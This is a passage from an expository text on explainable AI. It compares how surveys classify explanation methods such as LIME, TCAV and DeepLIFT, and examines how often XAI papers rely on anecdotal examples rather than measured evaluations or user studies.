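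| TCAV | Post-hoc | Cohort (one class of images) | Networks with layers and gradients | Exploits structure | Attribution to a concept | Numbers |

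## Why published taxonomies disagree

LIME has a different label under each of the six criteria. A survey writer who gives each method a single place has to pick one of these labels, and writers pick different ones. They also use different words for the same category. Translating the terms removes some of the disagreement, and much of the rest comes from mixing criteria. In a few cases, two surveys contradict each other on the same question.

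### Four large schemes

*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) sorts methods by which of four problems they solve. Model explanation means finding a readable model that imitates the whole black box, and outcome explanation means accounting for a single output. Model inspection means showing one property of the black box, such as how its output changes with one input. Transparent box design means building a model that is readable from the start.

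For the lender, a decision tree fitted to the model's scores would be a model explanation, and LIME's account of why the applicant was rejected would be an outcome explanation. A graph of the average score against years in the job would be model inspection. A short rule list trained on the lender's records would be transparent box design. The scheme combines stage with scope, but inspection doesn't fit neatly into either. The graph covers the whole model, as the surrogate tree does, and differs from it only in what the user sees.

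Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted about 400 contributions, first separating transparent models from post-hoc techniques. They then divided the techniques into six kinds: text explanations, visual explanations, local explanations, explanations by example, explanations by simplification (their term for surrogates) and feature relevance. Below that, they sorted by method and type of data. Their second taxonomy covers deep learning and uses criteria specific to neural networks.

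They also define explainability relative to an audience, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed division between transparent and opaque models. In their overview of model types, they mark linear regression as needing no post-hoc analysis, but in their discussion of it they accept that non-experts may need visualisations. The same model can therefore fall on either side of the division, depending on the audience.

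Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the existing schemes. They reviewed more than 70 surveys, described over 50 of them, and tried out the resulting taxonomy on more than 50 methods. Its top level follows the steps of building an explanation system: define the problem, design the component that produces explanations, and choose measures of quality. Under the second step, they separate three things that other surveys combine: what the explanation is about (for instance, the model's processing or its internal representations), what type of information it gives, and how it is presented to the user. A saliency map can therefore be labeled as explaining processing, giving feature importance and being visual, all at once.

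They also replace the two-way division by stage with four classes: inherently interpretable models; blended models, which are only partly readable; self-explaining models, which produce an explanation as an additional output; and post-hoc methods. LIME is a "corner case" even in this scheme, because it scores features and also approximates the decision boundary with a linear model that can itself serve as an explanation.

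Sokol and Flach proposed the most detailed scheme. According to Speith, they list more than 30 properties for describing a method, including the type of problem it handles, and propose recording them on fact sheets. Speith concedes that this is more a checklist than a taxonomy, but objects that nobody can get an overview from so many properties. Thirty properties with only two possible values each would allow more than a billion different combinations.

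### One method under several labels

Speith compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Most of them distinguish methods by stage, applicability and scope, and he finds no other distinctions shared by the whole group. He also identifies four ways of building a taxonomy.

Samek and Müller (2019) sort methods mainly by functioning, while McDermid and colleagues (2021) sort them mainly by result. Five papers, including those by Sokol and Flach and by Vilone and Longo, use separate dimensions, which Speith calls the conceptual approach. The other four mix all of these approaches, including the papers by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues (2021), and Belle and Papantonis (*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*).

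Speith then looked up the same methods in several surveys. The table shows the five most telling cases; a dash means he lists no classification from that survey.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Explanation by simplification | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Explaining with surrogates |
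| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local explanation | Example-based explanation | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Leveraging structure |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient-based) | Explaining with local perturbations |

The four descriptions in the table's LIME row are compatible, and three of them are synonyms. "Surrogate model", "explanation by simplification" and "explaining with surrogates" all mean that LIME fits a simpler model to the original. McDermid and colleagues instead describe what people read off that simpler model.

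The labels for counterfactual explanations are also compatible, although they mean different things. "Local" means that the explanation concerns one output, and "example-based" means that it consists of a hypothetical case. Belle and Papantonis add some confusion by listing counterfactuals under local explanation in their overview but describing them in the section on simplification.

TCAV's two labels look unrelated because they describe different parts of the procedure. Samek and Müller probably used "meta-explanation" to refer to the last step, which combines the results for individual photographs. Angelov and colleagues based their label on the concepts the method uses. A reader who saw only one label would learn little about the other part.

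The classifications in the last two rows conflict directly, since both surveys base them on how the method gets its information. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) compares an input's activations with those of a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the input features. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller say that DeepLIFT exploits the model's structure and that Integrated Gradients works by perturbation.

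The surveys conflict because DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients each compare the real input with a substitute and also send information backwards through the network. McDermid and colleagues classified DeepLIFT by the comparison and Integrated Gradients by the backward pass, while Samek and Müller did the reverse. Both surveys identify features the methods do have, but they make the mistake of allowing only one entry per method.

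### Where the conflicts come from

Vocabulary is the easiest cause to fix. "Feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are similar enough for a reader to guess that they belong together. Speith thinks "simplification" does more harm, because it suggests that the original model has been simplified. Methods that modify the architecture do simplify the model, but the term is also applied to LIME, which leaves the original model unchanged.

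Mixing several criteria on one level causes more lasting trouble. The four mixed taxonomies all divide post-hoc methods into roughly the same four groups: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Each group is defined by a different criterion, so a single method can fit several groups, and whoever classifies it has to pick one.

When LIME explains why a network labelled a photograph a zebra, it fits a simpler model, scores patches of the photograph, displays the scores as a picture and covers only that one output, so it belongs in all four groups. A method can have any combination of these four properties, including none, which gives sixteen possibilities, but a diagram with four boxes has room for only four of them.

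Readers usually assume that categories on the same level of a taxonomy are mutually exclusive, and few survey writers tell them otherwise. Speith found one clear exception, a survey in which Minh and colleagues acknowledge that some methods fit several categories. He also found that the categories had misled survey writers. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, list no local or visual explanations among model-specific methods. Yet a saliency map is model-specific because it needs the network's gradients, local because it explains one output, and visual because it is a picture. Perhaps these writers had already put saliency maps under feature relevance, which would have left the local and visual categories looking empty.

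Despite these faults, Speith recommends the mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they bring the main distinctions together and cite many methods. He also warns that their diagrams are "highly misleading". Newcomers are the least likely to notice that the boxes overlap, so his recommendation makes more sense for the lists of methods than for the diagrams.

### Speith's remedies

Speith presents a taxonomy with separate dimensions. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing between them, but leaves both for later work.

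The six-criterion taxonomy classifies methods on each criterion separately and allows more than one category per criterion. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients could each have two entries for functioning, which would resolve the conflict between the two surveys.

The dimensions are less independent than they appear in the diagram. Applicability concerns only post-hoc methods, and functioning limits it further. A method that exploits a network's structure can't work on every model, whereas one that only perturbs inputs and records outputs usually can. This overlap does no harm in practice, but six labels can give less information than six independent ones would.

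They still allow a great many combinations. For post-hoc methods, the scheme has two values for scope, two for applicability, four for functioning, three for result and seven for output format. (To the five formats of Vilone and Longo, Speith adds arguments, which set out the features for and against a decision, and models.) With one value per dimension, that makes

$$2\times2\times4\times3\times7=336$$

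possible profiles, more than the 312 papers introducing a method that Nauta and colleagues found. Nobody would want to draw such a diagram with every method in it.

A database handles this better because the lender's staff could filter for local, model-agnostic methods with textual output and compare the results. Speith sees the fact sheets of Sokol and Flach as a start, but wants something that anyone can search and sort. But two contributors who disagree about how a method works will enter different labels unless the database comes with definitions and worked examples for the hard cases.

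The decision tree would start from the user's situation. Speith took the idea from Arya and colleagues, who built a taxonomy out of questions developers might ask themselves. An early question might be whether the system already exists. The lender's does, so the lender needs a post-hoc method unless it is willing to replace the model. The next question might be who will read the explanation. An applicant who wants to know what to change would get a counterfactual, and a developer looking for a fault would get an attribution.

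Arya and colleagues wanted each question to appear only once in the tree. Speith allows repetition, since one method can serve several purposes. He also suggests different trees for different fields. A tree for fields where lives are at stake, for example, might exclude some post-hoc methods, as Rudin would want.

### Counterfactuals and TCAV under one heading

Speith tests his taxonomy on counterfactual explanations and TCAV, the two methods that earlier surveys had classified least consistently. He files both under feature relevance. In his view, counterfactuals quantify the relevance of the model's inputs, while TCAV quantifies the relevance of concepts that the user defines. He suggests that subcategories for the type of feature could record this difference.

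This is defensible for TCAV, because the method returns a number for each concept, and users can compare the number for stripes with the number for another texture. But the number measures relevance in a narrow sense. It is the share of photographs whose zebra score the concept would raise, regardless of how much. A concept that raises every zebra score gets a TCAV score of 1, whether the increases are tiny or large.

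Counterfactuals are harder to treat as relevance scores. The rejected applicant could have got the loan with £15,000 more income or with £10,000 less debt. Read as a relevance score, each statement would give all the relevance to the feature it changes and none to the other, yet both are true of the same model and applicant. SHAP values also depend on the choice of comparison, but once a user has fixed the typical applicant, the debt has a single value of −12.5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods indicate which features matter, but not in themselves how much.

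The proposed subcategories would separate TCAV, which uses concepts, from SHAP, which uses inputs. But they would group SHAP with counterfactuals, which also use inputs, and an applicant who confuses those two could take bad advice. Schwalbe and Finzel avoid this by giving contrastive and counterfactual examples their own output type, separate from feature importance. They list TCAV's concept vectors under another output type, prototypes, because each vector represents a typical pattern of activations. However, their types also overlap, because they list one contrastive method under both counterfactuals and feature importance.

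### Whether the field needs a single taxonomy

Speith argues that the field is too broad for one taxonomy to be both complete and usable, so he does not regard the variety as a defect. He refers to explanatory pluralism, the view in philosophy of science that one phenomenon may call for several kinds of explanation. A taxonomy by functioning suits people who develop new methods, because they benefit from seeing how existing ones work. People who build an application usually know what their users need to see, so they will find a suitable method faster in a taxonomy by result. Psychologists might prefer to sort methods by the kind of explanation people find helpful, though none of the eleven papers uses this as its main principle.

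*XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 surveys of the field, takes the same position and offers a taxonomy for another purpose. It arranges its material by the five steps of software development: requirement analysis, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. A team can look up what it needs at its current step. This arrangement would seem strange to a reader who wants to know how LIME differs from SHAP, because it was made for development teams.

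This defence works well for the choice of criteria, such as sorting counterfactuals by scope in one survey and by result in another. It cannot justify contradictory answers to the same question, as with DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, or leaving local methods out of the model-specific ones. A developer and a psychologist may want different taxonomies, but both need the methods to be classified correctly.

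### Taxonomies for language models

The surveys that Speith compared appeared before large language models became the main object of study. Since then, much research has moved to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. Some studies look for features, the units of information that a model represents internally, and others look for circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a particular task. Recent taxonomies have had to include this research.

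The division by stage has changed little. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) still separates intrinsic from post-hoc methods and puts most techniques for language models in the post-hoc class. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) adds a "prompt-time" class for self-explanation, in which a model writes an explanation with its answer. This class is close to Schwalbe and Finzel's earlier self-explaining class.

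Applicability has come to mean the kind of access a method needs. *Towards Transparent AI* records whether a method needs internal access to the model or only external access. For language models, this is often more useful to know, because many users can send text to a commercial model but cannot see its activations.

Scope survives as well, but recent surveys disagree about how it relates to mechanistic work:

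- *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "mechanistic explanations" as another name for global ones, which describe how the entire model works.
- *Towards Transparent AI* lists two mechanistic methods as local. One is ROME, which locates and edits a fact stored in a model, and the other is ACDC, which searches automatically for circuits.
- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) presents local, global and mechanistic research as three levels, although it also names local versus global scope as a dimension of its own.

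The evidence favours classifying what an explanation is about separately from its scope, meaning how many outputs it covers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces next. A mechanistic explanation of this kind is still local by the usual definition, however deep inside the model it goes.

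Overlapping and mismatched categories still appear in recent taxonomies. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) divides the subject into four "dimensions": post-hoc explainability, mechanistic interpretability, human-centric explainability, and applications and challenges. The first two overlap, because researchers usually do mechanistic work on models that are already trained, which makes most of it post-hoc. The fourth is not a kind of method.

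*Agentic Large Language Models* and the survey by Barez and colleagues make a more substantial change, using four families: behavioural, attribution, concept-based and mechanistic. Barez and colleagues distinguish them by the evidence they provide. Behavioural methods show what a model does with given inputs, attribution methods show which inputs influenced an output, and concept-based methods show which human concepts the model's activations encode. Mechanistic methods must both examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them.

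Suppose the lender had used a neural network, and a researcher trained a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict applicants' postcodes from the activations at some layer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about postcodes. The network may still make no use of it. To find out, the researcher could take the direction $v$ (of length one) along which the probe reads the postcode, remove it from the activations $a$, and run the rest of the network, $h$, on what remains:

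$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v,\qquad \text{effect}=h(a)-h(a').$$

If the score changes, something encoded along that direction affected it. The cause may not be the postcode, because the same direction may also encode income, so the researcher would need further tests. But the intervention supports a causal claim, which the probe alone could not.

"Mechanistic" therefore describes how a researcher uses a tool rather than the tool itself. The same probe counts as concept-based when a researcher only reads from it and as mechanistic when they use it to intervene. Barez and colleagues accept this overlap and note that attribution methods also become closer to mechanistic analysis when researchers apply them to internal layers.

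The older criteria cut across the four families. Concept-based methods include post-hoc ones such as TCAV, but also concept bottleneck models, which are at least partly ante-hoc because they are built to compute a set of named concepts first and predict from those. Readers also cannot infer from a method's family what access to the model it requires. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as studying a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, which is all that LIME does, yet they place LIME under attribution.

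### Categories and faithfulness

Sorting methods by evidence is more relevant to whether an explanation is true than sorting them by the older criteria, but it only identifies the kind of claim a method can support. A researcher can intervene on a network and still draw the wrong conclusion. The older criteria classify LIME as local, model-agnostic and perturbation-based, but this classification does not show whether a particular LIME explanation describes the model correctly.

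In the loan example, LIME's linear model adds five points for each further year in the job. For someone with the rejected applicant's income and debt but two and a half years in the job, it predicts a score of 37.5, which matches the lender's model exactly. For someone with eight years, it predicts 65 and an approval, while the lender's model gives 45 and a rejection. The method and all its labels are the same in both cases, although the prediction is accurate only in the first.

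Speith suggests that fidelity could be another dimension, so that people could choose more faithful methods when more is at stake. He expects model-specific methods to be more faithful because they use the model's internals, but he argues this without measuring it. As the loan example suggests, it would be hard to assign each method a single value, because faithfulness also depends on the model, the input and the settings. Schwalbe and Finzel therefore treat it as a measure to apply to a finished explanation system, not as a property for classifying methods.

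Schwalbe and Finzel consider fidelity settled for only one category, interpretable models that serve as their own explanations. These have 100% fidelity because there is no second model that could differ from them. Self-explaining models have no such guarantee. Schwalbe and Finzel describe an image classifier with a second network that writes a justification for each label. Training rewards the second network for sentences that set the class apart from other classes. It could therefore learn to mention a bird's red head because birds of that species have red heads, whether or not the head affected the classification.

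For everything else, somebody has to check the explanation against the model. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often judge interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible, instead of testing the methods rigorously.

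## What counts as anecdotal evidence and how common it is

When researchers judge a method by whether its results look plausible, their evidence in the paper is often one figure with a few explanations and a sentence saying that they make sense. Critics call this anecdotal evidence, but their definitions differ. Nauta and colleagues describe it as showing individual, possibly cherry-picked examples that look reasonable. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, describe it as "small-scale qualitative validation". A few randomly selected heatmaps that somebody inspects by eye fit the second description but not the first, since nobody has picked the good ones.

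### A strict definition

Strictly defined, anecdotal evidence consists of individual examples, chosen without a stated rule, that a paper offers as proof that its method works. Nearly every paper about heatmaps includes example heatmaps, but these are just illustrations if the paper's evidence is elsewhere. The complaint about anecdotal evidence concerns papers that offer no other support for their method.

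Several kinds of evidence look similar on the page:

| Kind of evidence | What distinguishes it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal evidence | No stated rule for choosing the examples | The method sometimes gives results that look right |
| Proof of concept | A modest claim: the method runs, or can produce a certain output | Such an output is possible |
| Case study with a selection rule | The rule would have picked the same cases however they turned out | What the method does in cases of that kind |
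| Random sample of outputs | Chance decides which outputs readers see | Roughly how often the outputs look right |
| Measured evaluation | A stated measure, calculated over many outputs | How the method scores on that measure |
| User study | People use or rate explanations under a set procedure | What the explanations do for those people on that task |

A proof of concept and an anecdotal argument can use the same figure. One heatmap is enough to show that a method can produce a heatmap for a given network, but it is only anecdotal evidence for a paper's conclusion that the method reveals which parts of the input the network uses.

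Evaluations in the last two rows aren't necessarily good tests either. A measured evaluation is controlled only if it has a comparison condition and a result that could count against the method. A user study that shows participants only the researchers' best explanations measures how people react to those explanations.

### Six heatmaps

Suppose a paper introduces a heatmap method and shows six heatmaps, captioned "Examples of our method", from a test set of 1,000 animal photographs. In all six, the highlighted area covers the animal. If the paper concludes from these examples that the method works, it is relying on anecdotal evidence. The researchers could have filled the figure fifty times with good examples even if the highlighted area covered the animal in only 300 of the 1,000 photographs.

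A second paper makes the same claim and also shows six good heatmaps, but it states that a random number generator picked the photographs before anyone had seen the results. If a share $p$ of all the heatmaps look right, the chance that six random ones all do is

$$p^6.$$

For $p=0.3$ this probability is less than one in a thousand, and it reaches 5% only at about $p=0.61$. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that more than 60% of the heatmaps look right, which they could not infer from the first paper. The second paper's evidence is not anecdotal, but it is still limited. Neither paper tests whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the classifier used.

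Whether examples count as anecdotal evidence can depend on small differences in the caption. "Representative examples" gives only the researchers' opinion, while "the first six photographs in the test set" and "the six photographs with the most confident predictions" both give a selection rule. The second rule probably favours the method, but readers know about it and can allow for it. A random draw also loses its value if the researchers repeat it until they like the result. If each heatmap has a probability $p=0.6$ of being good, a single draw of six has a 5% chance of containing only good ones, but someone who makes ten draws and prints the best has a 38% chance of showing six good heatmaps.

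A rule can also determine only part of the selection. The TCAV paper shows the three pinstripe pictures that ranked closest to the "CEO" concept, but somebody had to choose stripes and CEOs from all the pairs of concepts one could compare. Readers can't judge from these three pictures how well the method works on other pairs.

### One paper in three

The best-known figure on anecdotal evidence comes from Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles of papers from their twelve conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", which gave them 606 papers. After they had removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, 361 remained, among them the 312 that introduced a method. For those 312, they report that:

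- 33% had only anecdotal evidence;
- 58% had some quantitative evaluation;
- 22% had a user study, and 23% of those studies used domain experts.

The last figure is a share of the user studies, so only about 16 papers, or 5% of the total, tested their explanations with domain experts. The categories overlap. Since 67% of the papers had something beyond anecdotal evidence, at least 58 + 22 − 67 = 13% had both a quantitative evaluation and a user study.

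The 33% figure depends on how Nauta and colleagues read the papers. They did not consider appendices, so they could have classed a paper as anecdotal even though its appendix contained a proper test. They also ignored measurements of the model's accuracy or the method's speed, as well as studies that used explanations to investigate the model, for example to look for bias. An "anecdotal only" paper may therefore contain many quantitative results. Excluding accuracy seems right, since a classifier's accuracy does not show whether an explanation of it is correct.

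As they describe their protocol, they did not record how each paper's examples were chosen. They would probably have classed the paper with six random heatmaps as anecdotal too, so the share that meets the strict definition could be somewhat below 33%. The title search would have missed some new methods. The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, for instance, appeared at one of the twelve conferences in 2017, but its title contains none of the search words. The 312 papers are thus a large sample of the new methods at these conferences, but not a complete list.

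Some papers without quantitative evaluation justified leaving it out, either by arguing that their model was readable by design and needed no test or by offering mathematical theory in support of their claims. Theory is not anecdotal evidence, because proofs such as those behind SHAP don't depend on examples. The claim about readable models is weaker, and Nauta and colleagues answer it with Lipton's point that such models can be too large to understand.

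From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Nauta and colleagues leave 2014 and 2015 out of this trend because they had only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. Papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one also became much more common in 2019 and 2020. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation practice is maturing.

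But a paper could count as quantitative by measuring just one of the twelve quality properties that Nauta and colleagues distinguish. 73 papers measured exactly one, and it was often plausibility. Measuring how well a thousand heatmaps agree with what people expect is more systematic than showing six good ones, but it doesn't test whether the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

### The older figures

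Nauta and colleagues compare their results with two lower figures from earlier reviews. They report that only 5% of the papers Adadi and Berrada analysed in 2018 evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites what is probably the same figure, 5% of 381 papers, but describes it as the share that focused explicitly on a deeper evaluation of explanation methods. A paper can test its own method thoroughly without focusing on evaluation, so if the second description is right, the 5% is weak evidence of how often researchers test the methods they propose.

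The other figure comes from *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), which covers 190 studies that presented an explanation technique or tool. Nauta and colleagues quote it as finding that only 21% of these studies contained "any form of evaluation, except from toy examples". The other 79% would then have had only toy examples or no evaluation, which is close to anecdotal evidence.

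Nunes and Jannach, however, looked at a different kind of system. Their search, run in August 2016, covered software that gives advice to end users, such as recommender systems and the expert systems of earlier decades. They excluded visualisations made for data scientists and papers that extracted rules from a neural network but did not describe how users would see them. Of the 190 studies, 89 described a tool with an explanation facility, a type of paper much more common in the early years of that literature.

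Nauta and colleagues take their higher figures as a sign that evaluation has become more extensive, though they acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have contributed. Neither comparison is strong evidence for this, because the 5% may measure something else and the 21% describes different systems. The trend within their own sample is better evidence.

### Tests with people: 22%, 11% or 0.7%

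Estimates of the share of papers that test explanations with people differ by a factor of thirty. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest. *Position*, the 2026 paper with the practitioner survey, also used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers, and its estimate falls between the lowest and highest.

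| Count | Papers in the denominator | Years | What counts as a test with people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, from twelve conferences | 2014–2020 | A user study in the main text | 22% |
| *Position* | 617 mainly about explainability, from three machine-learning conferences | 2023–2024 | A user study that the paper claims to contain, according to a language model | 11% |
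| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract | About a decade | A study that readers confirmed, in a paper whose title or abstract matched a second search | 0.7% |

The second search explains much of why the lowest figure is so low. Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database and then narrowed the 18,254 results to papers likely to involve people. They kept a paper only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study", so a paper whose abstract said "we conducted a user study with 40 radiologists" would have failed unless it also contained a listed combination.

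Only 253 papers passed. Three people scored each one, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 tested their explanations with people and 109 did not. Some of the 109 used human feedback only to train a model or compared their results with human labels, and others claimed their method was explainable by design.

Of the relevant papers that Suh and colleagues read, 54% contained a test with people. To get 0.7%, they divided the 128 papers with such a test by all 18,254 papers, which assumes that none of the 18,001 papers that failed the second search contained one. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, and the paper's title claims more than the search can establish. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%, but they give no reason why the error could not be larger. Reading a random 200 of the papers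 they left unread would have given a much better estimate. If 10% of those had contained a human test, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points either way.

The other two counts suggest that the search missed a lot. Nauta and colleagues' 22% amounts to about 69 papers, and the 11% in *Position* to about 65. Their total of about 134 is more than the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in the entire literature. The comparison is rough, because many conference papers use only the term "interpretability" and would not have been among the 18,254.

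Suh and colleagues' description of the 128 studies is better supported. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three domain experts. Many recruited college students, even where the intended users were doctors or pilots. Some just asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse one. All of these count as tests with people in the 0.7% figure, and nothing suggests that the other two counts used stricter criteria.

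The gap between 22% and 11% comes partly from the denominator, since *Position* includes papers that don't propose a method. But 77% of its papers do, so even if every user study were in one of those, the share among them would be only about 14%. The choice of conferences probably matters more. *Position* covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which are general machine-learning conferences, while Nauta and colleagues also included conferences on computer vision, language and the web. When *Position* applied the same questions to 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference, it found user studies in 19% and 20%. These figures are close to the older 22%, so a general decline in user studies since 2020 is unlikely.

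### How far to trust the language model's answers

The researchers used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to record what the papers claim, not to judge whether their tests were sound. According to its answers, 56% of the 617 papers claim to have tested the faithfulness of their explanations, and 74% claim to compare their work with existing methods. The 56% could include a paper that printed six heatmaps and called this a faithfulness test.

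To check the model's answers, the researchers answered 25 random pairs of a paper and a question by hand and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. If every question was equally likely to be drawn, the chance that the sample contained no question about user studies was $(19/20)^{25}$, or about 28%.

Errors matter most where the true share is small. Suppose that the model answers wrongly at a rate $e$, whatever the correct answer is, and that the true share of papers is $r$. The share it reports is then

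$$r(1-e)+(1-r)\,e.$$

With an error rate of $e=0.12$, the model would report user studies in 12% of the papers even if none contained any. It reported them in 11%, so its error rate on this question must be lower. This is plausible, since a user study is easier to recognise than, say, a formal definition of explainability, but a check of 25 answers is too small to confirm it. An error rate of 0.12 would hardly affect the figure for faithfulness, where a reported 56% would correspond to a true 58%.

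### What practitioners do

Most of these counts concern what researchers publish about their methods. The practitioner survey in *Position* asked people how they had checked the explanations in one of their own recent projects. It had 43 respondents, but the main results leave out nine who had used only readable models and so did not have to check a separate explanation. Of the remaining 34, about 70% worked in academia. They could give more than one answer:

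| How they evaluated correctness | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a clear quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not evaluate, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
| Did not evaluate, and were not sure whether the explanations were correct | 3 |

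The five who relied on their expectations used much the same reasoning as a paper that offers six good heatmaps as evidence. The most common answer, comparison with expert knowledge, is harder to classify because the survey does not say whether the expert went through a fixed list of cases and recorded every disagreement, which is a measured evaluation, though one of plausibility, or glanced at a few outputs and approved them, which is anecdotal evidence.

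Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. As reasons for choosing a method, 18 cited how easy it was to implement or how well documented it was, 16 cited its popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research and testing. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. The researchers warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

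### No newer figure for anecdotal evidence alone

None of the later counts uses the measure behind the 33%. Suh and colleagues looked only for tests with people, so they count a paper with careful measurements but no participants among those that fall short. None of the 20 questions in *Position* asks whether a paper has only anecdotal evidence. *Position* cites the "1 in 3" from Nauta and colleagues for how common the problem is, although their sample ends in 2020.

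The closest newer count is in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), a review of 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024. It sorts evaluation into consultation with experts, anecdotal evidence and quantitative metrics, and finds that most of the articles rely on anecdotal evidence or expert opinion. But that result combines two categories, and careful expert review is better evidence than a few chosen examples. The review also covers a different kind of work, because it excluded articles that introduced a new method without describing an application. Most of its articles therefore apply existing tools such as SHAP and LIME to problems in medicine, farming or industry. Researchers who use SHAP to study cancer data may not see testing SHAP as part of their job.

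The answers in *Position* give a rough upper limit on the share of recent papers at the three machine-learning conferences that had only anecdotal evidence. If 56% tested faithfulness systematically, that share is at most 44%. It could be far lower, because the 44% also includes user studies, theoretical work and papers that measured something other than faithfulness. It could also be higher than 44% if some of the claimed tests were only a few chosen examples.

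## The argument that convincing examples are not enough

Three papers supply most of the argument that chosen examples are weak evidence. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described two common ways of evaluating interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people could interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and looked for the best model in that class. Both approaches relied on "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some value in this, because explanations are for people, and one that seems reasonable to people has passed a first test. But this test can't show, for example, whether a model with few inputs is easier to understand than one with few prototypes, so they called for definitions backed by evidence.

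Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticised two assumptions that often go unchecked: that a method reports meaningful properties of the model, and that the examples on display are representative. They also asked researchers to make claims that a test could refute. Together, these points give the following argument:

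1. The claim that needs support is that the method reports what the model does.
2. A reader who sees an example can judge only whether it looks right.
3. An explanation can look right and be wrong, or look wrong and be right.
4. The researchers selected the examples, so the examples give no failure rate.
5. The researchers named no result beforehand that would count against the method.

The examples alone therefore give the claim little support. They are not evidence against the method either, since good and useless methods can both produce a page of attractive examples.

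### Looking right and being right

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. The lender's written-out scoring rule is an exception, but when the model is a network of ten million weights, readers can only compare the explanation with their own ideas about loans or zebras.

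Suppose the lender uses a neural network, and an explanation method identifies the input that mattered most in a rejection. Most readers would expect that input to be debt and would be surprised if it were the applicant's postcode.

| Explanation | The network relied on debt | The network relied on the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| "Debt mattered most" | Looks right, is right | Looks right, is wrong |
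| "The postcode mattered most" | Looks wrong, is wrong | Looks wrong, is right |

A reader can see which row the explanation belongs to, but not which column.

LIME's explanation of the text classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" looked wrong because the classifier was at fault. Anyone who judged LIME by whether its output made sense as an account of Christianity and atheism would have counted its most useful result as a failure. When a second model writes the explanations, they can look right even though the first model is at fault, particularly if the second model learned from justifications that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge uses a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation shows how the model made it.

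Choosing examples by how they look can remove the most informative ones. If the network relied on the postcode for ten out of 100 applicants, a perfectly faithful method would show this in all ten explanations. A researcher who wanted sensible-looking examples would leave those ten out.

Jacovi and Goldberg also deny that better user performance shows that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. People who always accept its answer also get 80 right, while people who reverse the answer whenever they see highlighted punctuation get all 100. The highlighting helps them even though the system chose the words and punctuation marks at random and the model may have ignored them. A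 real system would give a weaker signal, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right could help users in the same way.

### What selection does to the evidence

The effect of selection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a useless method produces a good-looking explanation for 5% of inputs, by luck and independently for each input. A researcher tries it on 100 inputs and prints four good results. The probability of finding at least four is

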